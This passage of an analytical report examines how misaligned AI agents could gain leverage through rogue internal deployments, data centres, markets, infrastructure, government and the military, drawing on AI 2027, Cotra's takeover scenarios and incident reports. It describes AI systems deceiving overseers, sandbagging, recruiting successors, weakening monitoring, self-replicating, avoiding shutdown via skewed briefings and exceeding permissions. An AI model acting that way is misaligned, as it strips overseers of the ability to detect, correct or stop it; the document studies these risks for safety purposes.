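The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people are too few to show how widespread the fear is in companies that employ thousands. Worried employees are also more likely to talk to a reporter. But neither company, in its reply, disputed the central claim that the unreleased models are hard to control. Mills also points out that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including the Hugging Face attack.

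### From a hidden deployment to hard power

Cotra was one of the three outside investigators of that attack. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), published two days after their report, describes how something similar could end in takeover.

The scenario starts with a rogue deployment, in which copies of a model keep running on the company's computers without its knowledge. These copies bring newer and more capable models into the group and try to make them loyal to it. They also weaken the company's security and monitoring so that the group can grow. Meanwhile, the company hands more of its work to the same models for ordinary business reasons, until the group in effect controls the company's operations and the development of future AI. If governments and armed forces fully depend on those systems by then, the group can seize hard power.

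Cotra expected frontier agents to be capable of the first step within six months, by the end of February 2027. This forecast covers only ability, and only for the first step. Cotra thinks the motive would require another jump as large as the one from the cheating of early 2026, when single agents edited their own test files, to the Hugging Face attack. The post uses the same comparison when it says the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to a takeover. That figure describes how much worse the behaviour had become and isn't a probability.

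The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. The July agents communicated covertly for days, though they barely tried to hide from people. Companies are clearly handing over more work to AI agents. The step in between, where agents recruit their successors to a lasting common cause, has the least support, since the July agents were mostly trying to pass a test.

Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, disputes the final step. Steckler, who once commanded a US Army company with about $400 million of equipment, agrees that escapes and hacks are serious. But to defeat a military, an AI would have to take over its weapons, build its own or persuade it not to fight, and each route has many physical and bureaucratic obstacles. An all-powerful superintelligence might overcome any one of these obstacles, but Steckler thinks it very unlikely that it would overcome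 them all. This is a good reason to doubt that control of a company would quickly lead to control of a country. It does not refute the earlier steps, and an AI developer that had lost control of its own research would be a grave problem even if no army obeyed the agents.

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) thought it plausible that within 5–10 years a population of AI systems could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without people. Until then, any rogue group of AI systems would need people to supply chips and electricity and to repair the machines, so it would have a strong reason to keep its host company profitable and to look useful.

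### *AI 2027*, step by step

The most detailed scenario of this kind is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025). Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher, and the scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as it develops models from Agent-1 to Agent-5. The scenario has two endings, and the table below follows the one in which OpenBrain keeps racing.

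| Date in the story | What happens | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's progress on algorithms 50% faster | Trends in computing power and test scores continue |
| January–February 2027 | Agent-2 triples the rate. OpenBrain keeps it in-house, and China steals a copy | The company's security can't stop a determined state |
| March–June 2027 | Agent-3 takes over coding, and progress reaches 10 times the old rate | Models start to reason in a form that people can't read |
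| September 2027 | Agent-4 surpasses every human AI researcher and also handles the company's cybersecurity. It is misaligned | Training rewards success at tasks more reliably than it rewards honesty |
| October 2027 | Staff find warning signs, and a whistleblower leaks their memo. A committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | The evidence stays circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is two months behind |
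| November–December 2027 | Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to senior officials | Agent-4 can solve the alignment problem for itself |
| 2028–2029 | Agent-5 directs an arms build-up and robot factories, then makes a secret deal with its Chinese counterpart | Rivalry overcomes the generals' doubts, and misaligned systems can bargain with each other |
| 2030 | The two systems' joint successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons | It no longer needs people and finds them in its way |

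Agent-4 has no reason to escape from its data centre and never tries. As long as it appears aligned, OpenBrain keeps giving it more responsibility and will let it design the next model. An escaped copy would lose that position and have to survive on stolen servers. This is the most persuasive reason for starting the story inside the developer, and it doesn't depend on the scenario's dates.

One warning sign is that copies of Agent-4 get better at some alignment research when staff add random noise to them, as if the noise were disrupting deliberate underperformance. Another is that probes of the model's internal activity show it thinking about deception and takeover during unrelated tasks. But the probes are prone to false alarms, so the less worried executives can argue that nobody has proved anything.

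Kokotajlo and colleagues consider their story much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, and they think the events of 2027 could plausibly run about five times faster or slower. They describe the agents' goals as very uncertain. They write that if the first systems to automate AI research still reason in mostly honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story becomes "importantly different and more optimistic". As far as they knew in 2025, no leading company had adopted unreadable reasoning. The cover stories that Mills's sources describe would be another way for misalignment to stay hard to notice.

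AI 2027 assumes less persuasive skill than many critics suppose. Agent-5 persuades people by giving excellent advice, trading favours and playing down the arguments against its own interests. AI 2027 maintains that the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at this as a typical corporate lobbyist.

They have revised the dates several times. When they published the scenario in April 2025, they thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their median forecasts were somewhat later, and Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. In July 2025 they moved the median about a year and a half later. That November, they added a note that they did not know exactly when such AI would arrive. By November 2026, their newest forecasts had moved back towards 2027.

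The early part of the story has been fairly accurate so far. In the story, the latest version of Agent-1 has doubled the speed of OpenBrain's work on algorithms by January 2027. The group estimated that the real speedup at Anthropic in autumn 2026 was a factor of 1.7, although the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. But a correct forecast of how fast research speeds up is little evidence about whether a model will become treacherous, or whether a committee would vote to keep using it.

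### How a three-month lead could grow

The best AI companies have been within a few months of one another, and customers can switch between them fairly easily. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, explains why this might not last. Suppose that two companies speed up equally, and one stays exactly three months behind the other. The gap in progress is then

gap = calendar lead × speed-up

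At today's estimated speedup of 1.7 times, a three-month lead equals about five months of progress at the old rate. At the tenfold speedup that OpenBrain reaches in June 2027, it equals two and a half years, and at Agent-4's fiftyfold speedup, more than 12 years.

These figures are for algorithms alone. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of ordinary AI progress to growth in computing power, which AI doesn't speed up in their story, so they estimate that making algorithms improve ten times faster makes overall progress roughly five times faster. The leader's advantage at that point is closer to 15 months than 30, which would still be much larger than any lead today.

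One company's lead in AI matters for misalignment because societies will increasingly use AI to guard against AI. Cotra expects software companies, auditors and armed forces to need AI for this because people alone will be too slow. If one company's model is far better than the rest, nobody else has a model good enough to check it, and the public may have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude".

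Cotra wants to require companies to sell any model that they use internally. That would stop a developer from secretly getting far ahead of everyone else, and it would let outsiders examine the model. In November, some insiders were discussing the opposite policy, which was to keep models internal. That policy would avoid spreading a dangerous model to people who will misuse it, but it would also hide the model from the outsiders most likely to notice that it is misaligned. A sensible compromise would be to give outside evaluators full access to internal models without putting them on sale, although evaluators can't reproduce the scrutiny of millions of customers.

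### Data centres as a second foothold

To keep running after its developer decides to shut it down, an agent needs computers that the developer doesn't control. Cloud providers rent these out and also host the data and software of thousands of other organisations, so an agent that compromised one provider could reach many of them. In *AI 2027*, the safety team finds that Agent-2 could probably hack into AI servers, install copies of itself and evade detection, though the team can't tell how well the copies would do after a few weeks.

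Researchers at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and ServiceNow have built a small version of this, a prototype virus that Clark describes in *Import AI 467*. The virus uses openly available AI models to break into computers, then runs those models on the victims' graphics chips to work out how to infect more machines. Defenders can't stop such a virus by closing one account or central server, because every victim with a suitable chip supplies it with computing power.

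In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could take over the entire internet within 6–12 months. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports the warning but is more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill one another. Even if Amodei is right about the ability, most computers on the internet are poorly suited to running a frontier model. Kokotajlo and colleagues put Agent-2's weights at about 2.5 terabytes and have it run on racks of specialised servers. An infected office computer couldn't hold it, let alone run it at a useful speed. The machines that could are concentrated in data centres, whose owners meter electricity and bill customers.

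People can also switch a data centre off, and in the story OpenBrain and the government agree on an emergency system for doing so. This makes an agent's access to the cloud easier to reverse than it first appears, if people know which data centre it is using and hospitals and banks don't depend on the same one. Inside the developer, an agent already has the right chips, and it is normal for unusual experiments to run overnight. The cloud is therefore a more plausible place for an agent to expand to than to start from.

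### Chips, guards, colleagues and competitors

Computing power also limits what a hidden group could do inside a developer, though perhaps less than one would expect. OpenBrain runs 250,000 copies of Agent-3 on 6% of its computers. At that rate, 700 copies, about as many agents as joined the attack on Hugging Face, would need less than 0.02%, which could easily go unnoticed among the company's other jobs. But a hidden group that tried to train its own successor would need so many of the computers that somebody would notice. OpenBrain's first AI coding workforce is equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed, yet it makes algorithmic progress only four times faster, mostly because there aren't enough chips for all the experiments. The hidden group's realistic option is to interfere with the model that the company is already training, so that training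 process deserves far more protection than the company's other jobs.

Security teams have advantages inside the developer that they would have nowhere else. They own the logs, can replay an agent's decisions and can look inside the model. An alert eventually exposed OpenAI's agents in July, but only after they had taken over a research cluster. But the defenders need AI as well. Models now find software flaws so quickly that developers rely on models to patch them in time. In AI 2027, OpenBrain makes the natural but disastrous choice of giving this job to Agent-4. A company could instead use a weaker model or a competitor's, which wouldn't share the aims of the agent it was guarding against, but security against outside hackers would be slower and probably worse.

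Employees might notice a misaligned agent, but that may not be enough to stop it. Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, counts three successive secret groups of agents at OpenAI over three months, while people remained "more or less in the dark" about the extent of it, although somebody on the staff had seen part of it in May. In *AI 2027*, employees also notice, but the decision that follows is the wrong one. Noticing therefore helps only if a company will stop using its most valuable model because of suspicious but inconclusive evidence. Several employees told Mills that executives had become out of touch with how severe the risks were. The delays to Astra and to Anthropic's training run are evidence that a company might stop, but a delay of some weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the system that does most of the company's research.

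Rival developers provide some check on one another, since customers can leave and a competitor's model can inspect a suspect one. But competition also makes it harder for a developer to stop. When the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenBrain's committee faced the same pressure, because a pause might have given the lead to a Chinese company two months behind. Cotra admits there is no neat answer. Several companies at the same level would prevent any one of them from becoming too powerful, but the closer the race, the less time each has to investigate a model that seems to be working against it.

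## How could an agent gain leverage through markets, infrastructure and government?

Most AI agents work outside AI developers, in jobs such as buying supplies, maintaining a water company's software or drafting letters in a ministry. These agents don't help train their successors, so any influence they have must come from the job itself. An agent's access gives it leverage when people can't refuse its demands or remove it without serious harm to themselves, for instance because it controls money they need or because nobody else still knows how to run the system.

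Organisations seem to be giving AI agents access faster than they learn to supervise them. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, cites a Deloitte survey in which almost a quarter of firms made at least moderate use of agents, but only one in five had a mature model for governing them. Deloitte surveyed firms that already used AI, so the share of all firms using agents is presumably lower.

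### Agents that spend and hire

Payment companies now let agents buy things under rules that software enforces. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, the user signs a digital "mandate" that either approves a particular basket of goods or, if the user will be away, sets conditions in advance, such as a product and a maximum price. The seller and the card company can then compare the purchase with the mandate. This check would probably have blocked the purchase that OpenAI's Operator made without asking.

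A payment can be within an agent's mandate even if the purchase is a bad one. A procurement agent could therefore favour one supplier repeatedly without ever exceeding its limits. If that supplier came to depend on the agent's orders, it would have its own reasons to resist the agent's replacement.

Large organisations can also overlook a lot of spending. Amazon accidentally spent $1.8 million on having Claude do menial coding, and nobody noticed for nearly five months, according to *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026). That is about $12,000 a day, but less than a thousandth of one percent of Amazon's planned capital spending for the year, which the technology news site GeekWire puts at $200 billion. There is no sign that the agent was after the money, but one that was could have escaped notice in the same way.

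Accountants have long guarded against dishonest buyers by having different people place the order, confirm the delivery and approve the invoice. This works against AI agents too, unless a firm gives all three jobs to copies of one model. Losing bidders are a further safeguard in public tenders, because they have a strong incentive to complain.

An agent with money can also hire people for tasks it can't do itself, such as photographing a building or signing for a parcel, and they needn't know who is paying or why. While testing GPT-4 before its release in 2023, researchers had it ask a worker on the site TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. Since February 2026 a website called RentAHuman has let agents hire people for physical errands, though when Reece Rogers of Wired tried it, the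 work on offer was largely publicity for AI start-ups.

There are limits to what an agent can do through hired people, though. It can't own property or open an ordinary bank account in its own name, so it needs a person or a company as a front, and banks must check who their customers are. Cryptocurrency avoids some of those checks, but they apply again when someone converts it to ordinary money to pay expenses such as rent. Workers can also gossip, quit or go to the police. Karnofsky's "headquarters", the property where AI systems could operate safely, would need people who stayed loyal after learning what they were part of, and small payments for errands don't secure that loyalty.

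AI agents have limited freedom to trade, even though trading looks like the quickest way for them to get rich. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, financial firms reported that only 2% of their AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions, though the share has probably grown since. Trading firms also limit positions and losses because they have seen how much trading without effective limits can lose. In August 2012, faulty software at the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, and the firm barely survived the week.

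Simulations give some reason to worry about how AI traders would behave. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023), GPT-4 managed a portfolio at an imaginary firm. It often traded on an insider tip that it knew was forbidden, and then usually hid this from its manager. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) found that simulated trading agents could learn to keep their profits above the competitive level without communicating. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a model might learn that market stress creates opportunities for profit, and then act to make stress more likely.

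A trading agent is more likely to gain leverage by making money for its firm than by secretly building wealth of its own. Secret wealth would be hard to build because other traders would exploit any predictable pattern and the profits belong to the firm. But a firm gives more capital to whatever has been making money, and it will be reluctant to shut down a profitable agent because of a few trades it can't explain.

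### One model in many banks

Regulators worry more about many AI systems failing together than about a single system accumulating wealth. In *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the financial regulators of the G20 countries, identified dependence on a few suppliers and correlated market behaviour as two of the main weaknesses that AI could make worse. It also warned that misaligned AI systems could harm financial stability by acting outside legal and ethical limits.

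AI systems can set off a chain of selling without communicating with each other. Suppose a widely used model misreads some news and rates a kind of bond as dangerous. Every bank that relies on the model sells at about the same time, and the price falls. The model treats the fall as evidence that its rating was right and recommends selling more. Banks that borrowed against the bonds must find cash, so they sell other assets, and losses spread to firms that never used the model.

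Suppose ten banks each have a 5% chance of a serious misjudgement in any month, and the financial system can cope unless five or more go wrong at once. The banks will average one serious misjudgement every two months whether or not they share a model. But sharing a model makes a crisis more likely, because the banks are then more likely to go wrong together.

| How the ten banks choose | Chance that five or more err in the same month |
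|---|---|
| Ten independent models | 0.006% (about 1 in 16,000) |
| Three models, used by four, three and three banks | 0.7% |
| Three models, used by five, three and two banks | 5.2% |
| One model | 5% |

As the third row shows, a system with three suppliers is as fragile as one with a single supplier if one of the three serves half the market.

Even the second row is optimistic, because it treats the models' mistakes as unrelated. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that on one benchmark, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to have more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A bank that buys a second model to check the first therefore gets less protection than it would if their errors were independent.

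A flaw shared by many banks is harder to remove, because a regulator who withdrew a model from half of them might cause the disruption he or she feared, but it doesn't give any agent control of a bank. Dependence on particular models was still limited in 2026, since customers got through nearly three weeks of that summer without Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Banks also hold capital against losses, exchanges can halt trading, and central banks can lend in a panic. These defences predate AI and can be used without knowing why everyone is selling. But in October 2025 the Financial Stability Board found that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how much firms depend on AI, so nobody can say with confidence which row of the table describes the real system.

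### Electricity, water, transport and communications

In infrastructure, AI mostly forecasts demand, schedules maintenance and helps to write software. Agents have much less access to the controls. Guidance published in December 2025 by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners advises operators to keep people in the loop and not to let language models make safety decisions. An agent without access to the controls could still gain influence, for instance by maintaining the software that engineers rely on.

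That is more dangerous when people have less time to catch errors. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are unavoidable, or "normal", in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little slack for catching errors. Jackson expects fast, unpredictable agents to cause such accidents too.

Electricity leaves the least time to respond to a disruption, because supply must match demand from second to second. Automatic protection disconnects equipment before it burns out, but this can spread a blackout. Water systems fail more slowly, because tanks hold a reserve and staff can often work the pumps by hand. When hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in November 2023, the staff switched to manual operation. But water utilities are short of money and expertise. Patching software and building defences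 can take them years, as it can for schools and hospitals, according to *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press report.

In transport and communications, one failure can disable the remedy for another. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at dark traffic lights. The cars could handle such junctions, but some sent confirmation requests to remote staff, and the requests arrived faster than people could answer them. The human oversight worked as designed, but it was designed for normal conditions. In July 2022, an error during an upgrade took down the Canadian network Rogers, which served more than 12 million customers. Its engineers lost hours because they relied on the same network to reach one another.

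### The outage Amazon disputes

The Amazon Web Services outage of December 2025, the best-known infrastructure failure involving an AI agent, was smaller than many retellings suggest. Bollinger and colleagues cite it as an example of a system that worked as designed and caused harm after deployment.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report on Amazon's Kiro tool. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make changes, and that it chose to delete and recreate the environment. Amazon treated such tools as extensions of the engineers using them, gave them the same permissions, and did not require a second approval.

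Amazon published a rebuttal saying that the disruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. It said the disruption did not affect computing, storage or databases, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, a mistake that "could occur with any developer tool". It also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS incident entirely false, and later told GeekWire that the other event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

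Both sides say an engineer had wider permissions than intended, and Amazon does not deny what the tool did with them. Amazon is right that this was a failure of access control, but access control is the main barrier between an agent and an institution's systems, and Amazon made peer review of access to live systems mandatory only after the incident. The incident is good evidence that a capable company can get permissions wrong, but it does little to show that agents already threaten infrastructure, because almost nothing depended on the service that failed.

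### A faulty file and 8.5 million computers

An incident that involved no AI agent better illustrates how harm spreads through dependence. The security company CrowdStrike sells software that detects intruders and has deep access to the computers it protects. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company released a routine update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024. The update contained faulty data that made Windows computers crash.

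An automated check should have caught the fault, but the check also had a bug. CrowdStrike released the file partly because it trusted that check and earlier updates had gone well, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024) reported that the crash hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines still grounded flights and hospitals lost systems. Microsoft attributed this to CrowdStrike's use by many enterprises that run critical services, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices*.

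CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that kept crashing often couldn't download the correction, so people had to repair many of them by hand. About 99% of the usual number of computers were back online by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). Recovery took ten days even though nobody was trying to obstruct it.

The insurance firm Parametrix put direct losses for the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. That is well above the $1.4 billion threshold at which Stix and colleagues would have called the incident a bounded loss of control if an AI system had been responsible. An agent that maintained software this widely used would have enormous reach without having to break into infrastructure such as power stations. But it could use that reach mostly to cause damage. Crashing an airline's computers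 wouldn't give the agent control of the airline, and thousands of engineers would urgently look for the cause.

### Could agents take over the internet?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026) imagines a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the July attack on Hugging Face but more capable. He worries that within 6–12 months (between March and September 2027), such a swarm could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers under common control. He estimates the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects the scale to grow if AI improves without the necessary guardrails.

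This is a conditional worry about capability, not a forecast. It also assumes that misalignment stays constant as capability rises, but in Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions far more often than an older model, and its successor did so less often. On the scale used by Stix and colleagues, $300 billion of damage would score about 78, which represents a disaster that people could eventually contain.

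Security specialists mostly doubted the prediction in replies collected by Sabin (2026) in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*. Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify called a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible, because it runs on so many different networks and technologies, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed to running costs. An ordinary botnet costs its owner almost nothing, while a swarm needs a model and the computing power to run it. A commercial provider can cut off the model, and a swarm that uses an open model still incurs computing costs.

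Lee's "leash" exists, but it works better in some cases than in others. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, has seen criminals move to open models after running into Claude's safeguards. The prototype virus from Toronto and its partners avoids the cost by running open models on its victims' chips. The virus also weakens one of two objections that Ortutay reports from John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University. Thickstun said the fear would be more realistic if there were theoretical evidence that models could replicate themselves on other systems. His other objection, that few places in the world could host the smartest models, still applies.

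Other critics dispute the diagnosis. Vishal Misra of Columbia University told Ortutay that OpenAI's agents did exactly what training had rewarded, in a test environment with extremely lax security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the attack negligence. Both may well be right about the cause, but the risk remains, because negligence is common and a botnet does the same damage whatever caused it.

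Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to slow the AI race. Under his plan, outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate on safety standards and speed, and governments would seek agreement with rivals such as China. Karpf (2026) objects on political grounds in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf has a point about who should set the pace, but a commercial motive doesn't make the technical claim false.

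A takeover of the entire internet by autumn 2027 seems unlikely, but serious harm wouldn't require one. Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel told Sabin that a swarm of agents could cause worldwide damage by breaking into a handful of popular software suppliers, and the damage from CrowdStrike's faulty file supports that. To turn such harm into leverage, the agents would have to threaten it, keep the ability to repeat it, and survive the search that followed.

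### Inside the ministry

Governments have adopted AI quickly, partly because developers have offered it to them almost free. In August 2025 the US government arranged for each of its agencies to get OpenAI's business version of ChatGPT for $1 for a year. The same month, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he regularly consulted AI tools for a second opinion. In September Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella "minister" for public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption.

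An AI assistant that summarises documents may have more influence than an AI with an official title, such as Diella. Whoever drafts a minister's briefing decides which options to include, and the minister seldom asks about others. An agent could therefore influence decisions without lying, by consistently leaving out one kind of option, such as replacing the agent. Officials who compared the briefings with the original papers would notice the pattern, but they may no longer have time to read those papers.

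Control over government administration gives direct power over people through decisions on benefits, taxes and permits. A bad automated system can stay in use for years. From 2015, Australia's Robodebt scheme used crude income averages to claim debts from welfare recipients, more than 400,000 of whom received unlawful demands. The government gave up the method only in late 2019, after a legal challenge. The software was primitive and had no aims, but officials kept using it because it appeared to save money.

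Courts eventually stopped Robodebt, and they could stop an agent too. Elections, auditors, journalists and rival departments are further obstacles, and the law still makes a minister or an official responsible for each decision. These checks work best when people know they have been harmed. Robodebt's victims knew because they received letters, but a skewed briefing has no obvious victim, so nobody would think of suing.

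### How persuasive are these systems?

An agent that can change people's minds needs fewer formal powers. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations matter because people in an experiment may say they agree just to be polite, but they don't usually give away money for that reason.

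Secret persuasion has been much less effective than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla ran an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, it had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single conversation in which the chatbot was openly persuasive.

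The comparison weakens the theory that an agent could covertly change a population's views, since two months of hints had about a twentieth of the effect of one honest argument. A one-point shift could still decide a close election if an agent reached every voter and the effect lasted, but most people don't often discuss economic policy with a chatbot, and rival campaigns would also be using AI.

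Neither study tested officials, who know their subject and have colleagues to consult. They also talk to their assistants about policy all day, unlike the people in the experiment. An agent in a ministry would probably gain the most influence by giving good advice openly and arguing well for it, much as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027*. This kind of influence is hard to forbid because the ministry bought the agent to give advice. But other people can check and answer an argument made openly.

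### Losing influence without an opponent

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control without either of the dangers described so far, an agent pursuing a goal or a fault that spreads. The idea has since reached a general audience. *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (CBS News, October 2026) quotes a researcher who calls it "a civilization-scale problem".

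Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because of deliberate mechanisms, such as elections and consumer choice, and partly because institutions depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a culture needs people to make and pass on its ideas. A government that ruins its people also ruins its tax revenue and may find that the police won't obey it. They think this dependence matters much more than people realise.

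AI could gradually remove people's influence over companies and governments through decisions that each seem sensible. A company replaces staff with agents because its competitors have. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, so the government raises more of its revenue from AI companies and pays more attention to what they need. Agents do the work of officials and police, so strikes and refusals to cooperate lose their force. People can still vote, but AI systems produce most of what they read, and the wealthiest interests have less and less to do with human welfare. Each change makes the next one easier, since economic power buys political influence and political decisions shape the economy.

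This scenario could occur even if every agent did exactly what its owner asked and none sought power, lied or resisted shutdown. Solving alignment in the usual sense, so that each system follows its operator's intentions, would therefore not be enough to prevent it, because operators who kept people on for those people's sake would still be at a competitive disadvantage.

Critics argue that people with loyal and very capable AI advisers would see the danger coming and use those advisers to prevent it. They also argue that institutions already serve many people whose work they don't need. Pensioners, for example, do well in most democracies because they vote and own property. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future state to countries that live on oil revenue and neglect their citizens, but Norway grew rich on oil and stayed democratic, which suggests that institutions built beforehand can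 survive such a change. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect a slower change, in which AI spreads through the economy over decades and people are increasingly employed in controlling it.

The point about Norway is good but incomplete, since its government still needs Norwegians as taxpayers, nurses and soldiers. No country has had voters who were economically unnecessary, so it is unknown what would happen to their voting rights. Even if loyal advisers warned everyone, each company might still be afraid to act first. But the theory gives no reason to think the process would run to the end. It shows a pressure in one direction, and societies have resisted such pressures before, for example by banning child labour when it was profitable. The theory also depends on AI replacing nearly all human work, and OpenAI's agents recently completed fewer than half of two-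 to four-hour research tasks without help.

The milder stages would make the other scenarios easier long before that. If a power-seeking agent arrived in a half-automated country, fewer officials could refuse an order and fewer companies could manage without the agent. It could also speed up the process by recommending further automation in good briefings with accurate figures. Aliquippa could run its pumping station by hand because it still employed people who knew how. A utility that had let those people go could not switch off its agent without also cutting off the water.

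## How could an agent gain hold of military force?

If an organisation can't or won't switch off a dangerous agent, a government can send armed people to cut the power. Most other safeguards rely on force as a last resort, so an agent that influenced an army would be harder to remove from anywhere else. It might gain that influence without commanding any weapons, by misleading officers or controlling the fuel and ammunition they depend on.

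### What armed forces use AI for

Much military AI does office work. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), which quotes CNN at length, lists budgeting, logistics and supply chains among the military's uses of AI, along with analysing raw intelligence and selecting targets. The Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025) notes that the United States already had software for planning the transport of troops and supplies in the late 1980s. It also cites estimates that worldwide military spending on AI doubled to $9.2 billion between 2022 and 2023 and will reach $38.8 billion by 2028.

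The best-known US system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to identify objects in drone footage. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, is Palantir's command software, which combines intelligence from many sources on one map and helps staff choose targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note saying that one of those targets was a school. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. But the military was already short of people who could check the AI's work when Maven began. Shanahan said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

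Language models spread quickly through the US Defense Department after January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released an "Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy". The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* quotes a memo that promised to give three million civilian and military staff access to leading models, at all classification levels. Under the strategy, new models should reach the department within 30 days of their public release. One of its projects, Agent Network, develops agents for tasks from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. But Ornedo (2026), in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, reports that the tools vary between offices and that there is no common standard for checking their output.

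The AI inside weapons is usually much simpler. Some drones in Ukraine carry a small program that keeps them on a target after jamming cuts the pilot's signal. More capable systems are in development, such as the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside a piloted jet and are controlled from it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The strategy conflicted with those limits because Hegseth wanted every AI contract to permit "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events from the court's opinion. On February 24, Hegseth told Amodei to accept the new term by February 27. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March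 3, Hegseth determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

The government had never before designated an American company a supply chain risk, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Anthropic sued in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic, which did not fit "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). A Pentagon official replied that the label still stood, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. On September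 25 a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a separate designation under a 2018 procurement law. The majority found "ample support" for the view that continuing to build Claude into the department's systems was a security risk. The industry group CCIA objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

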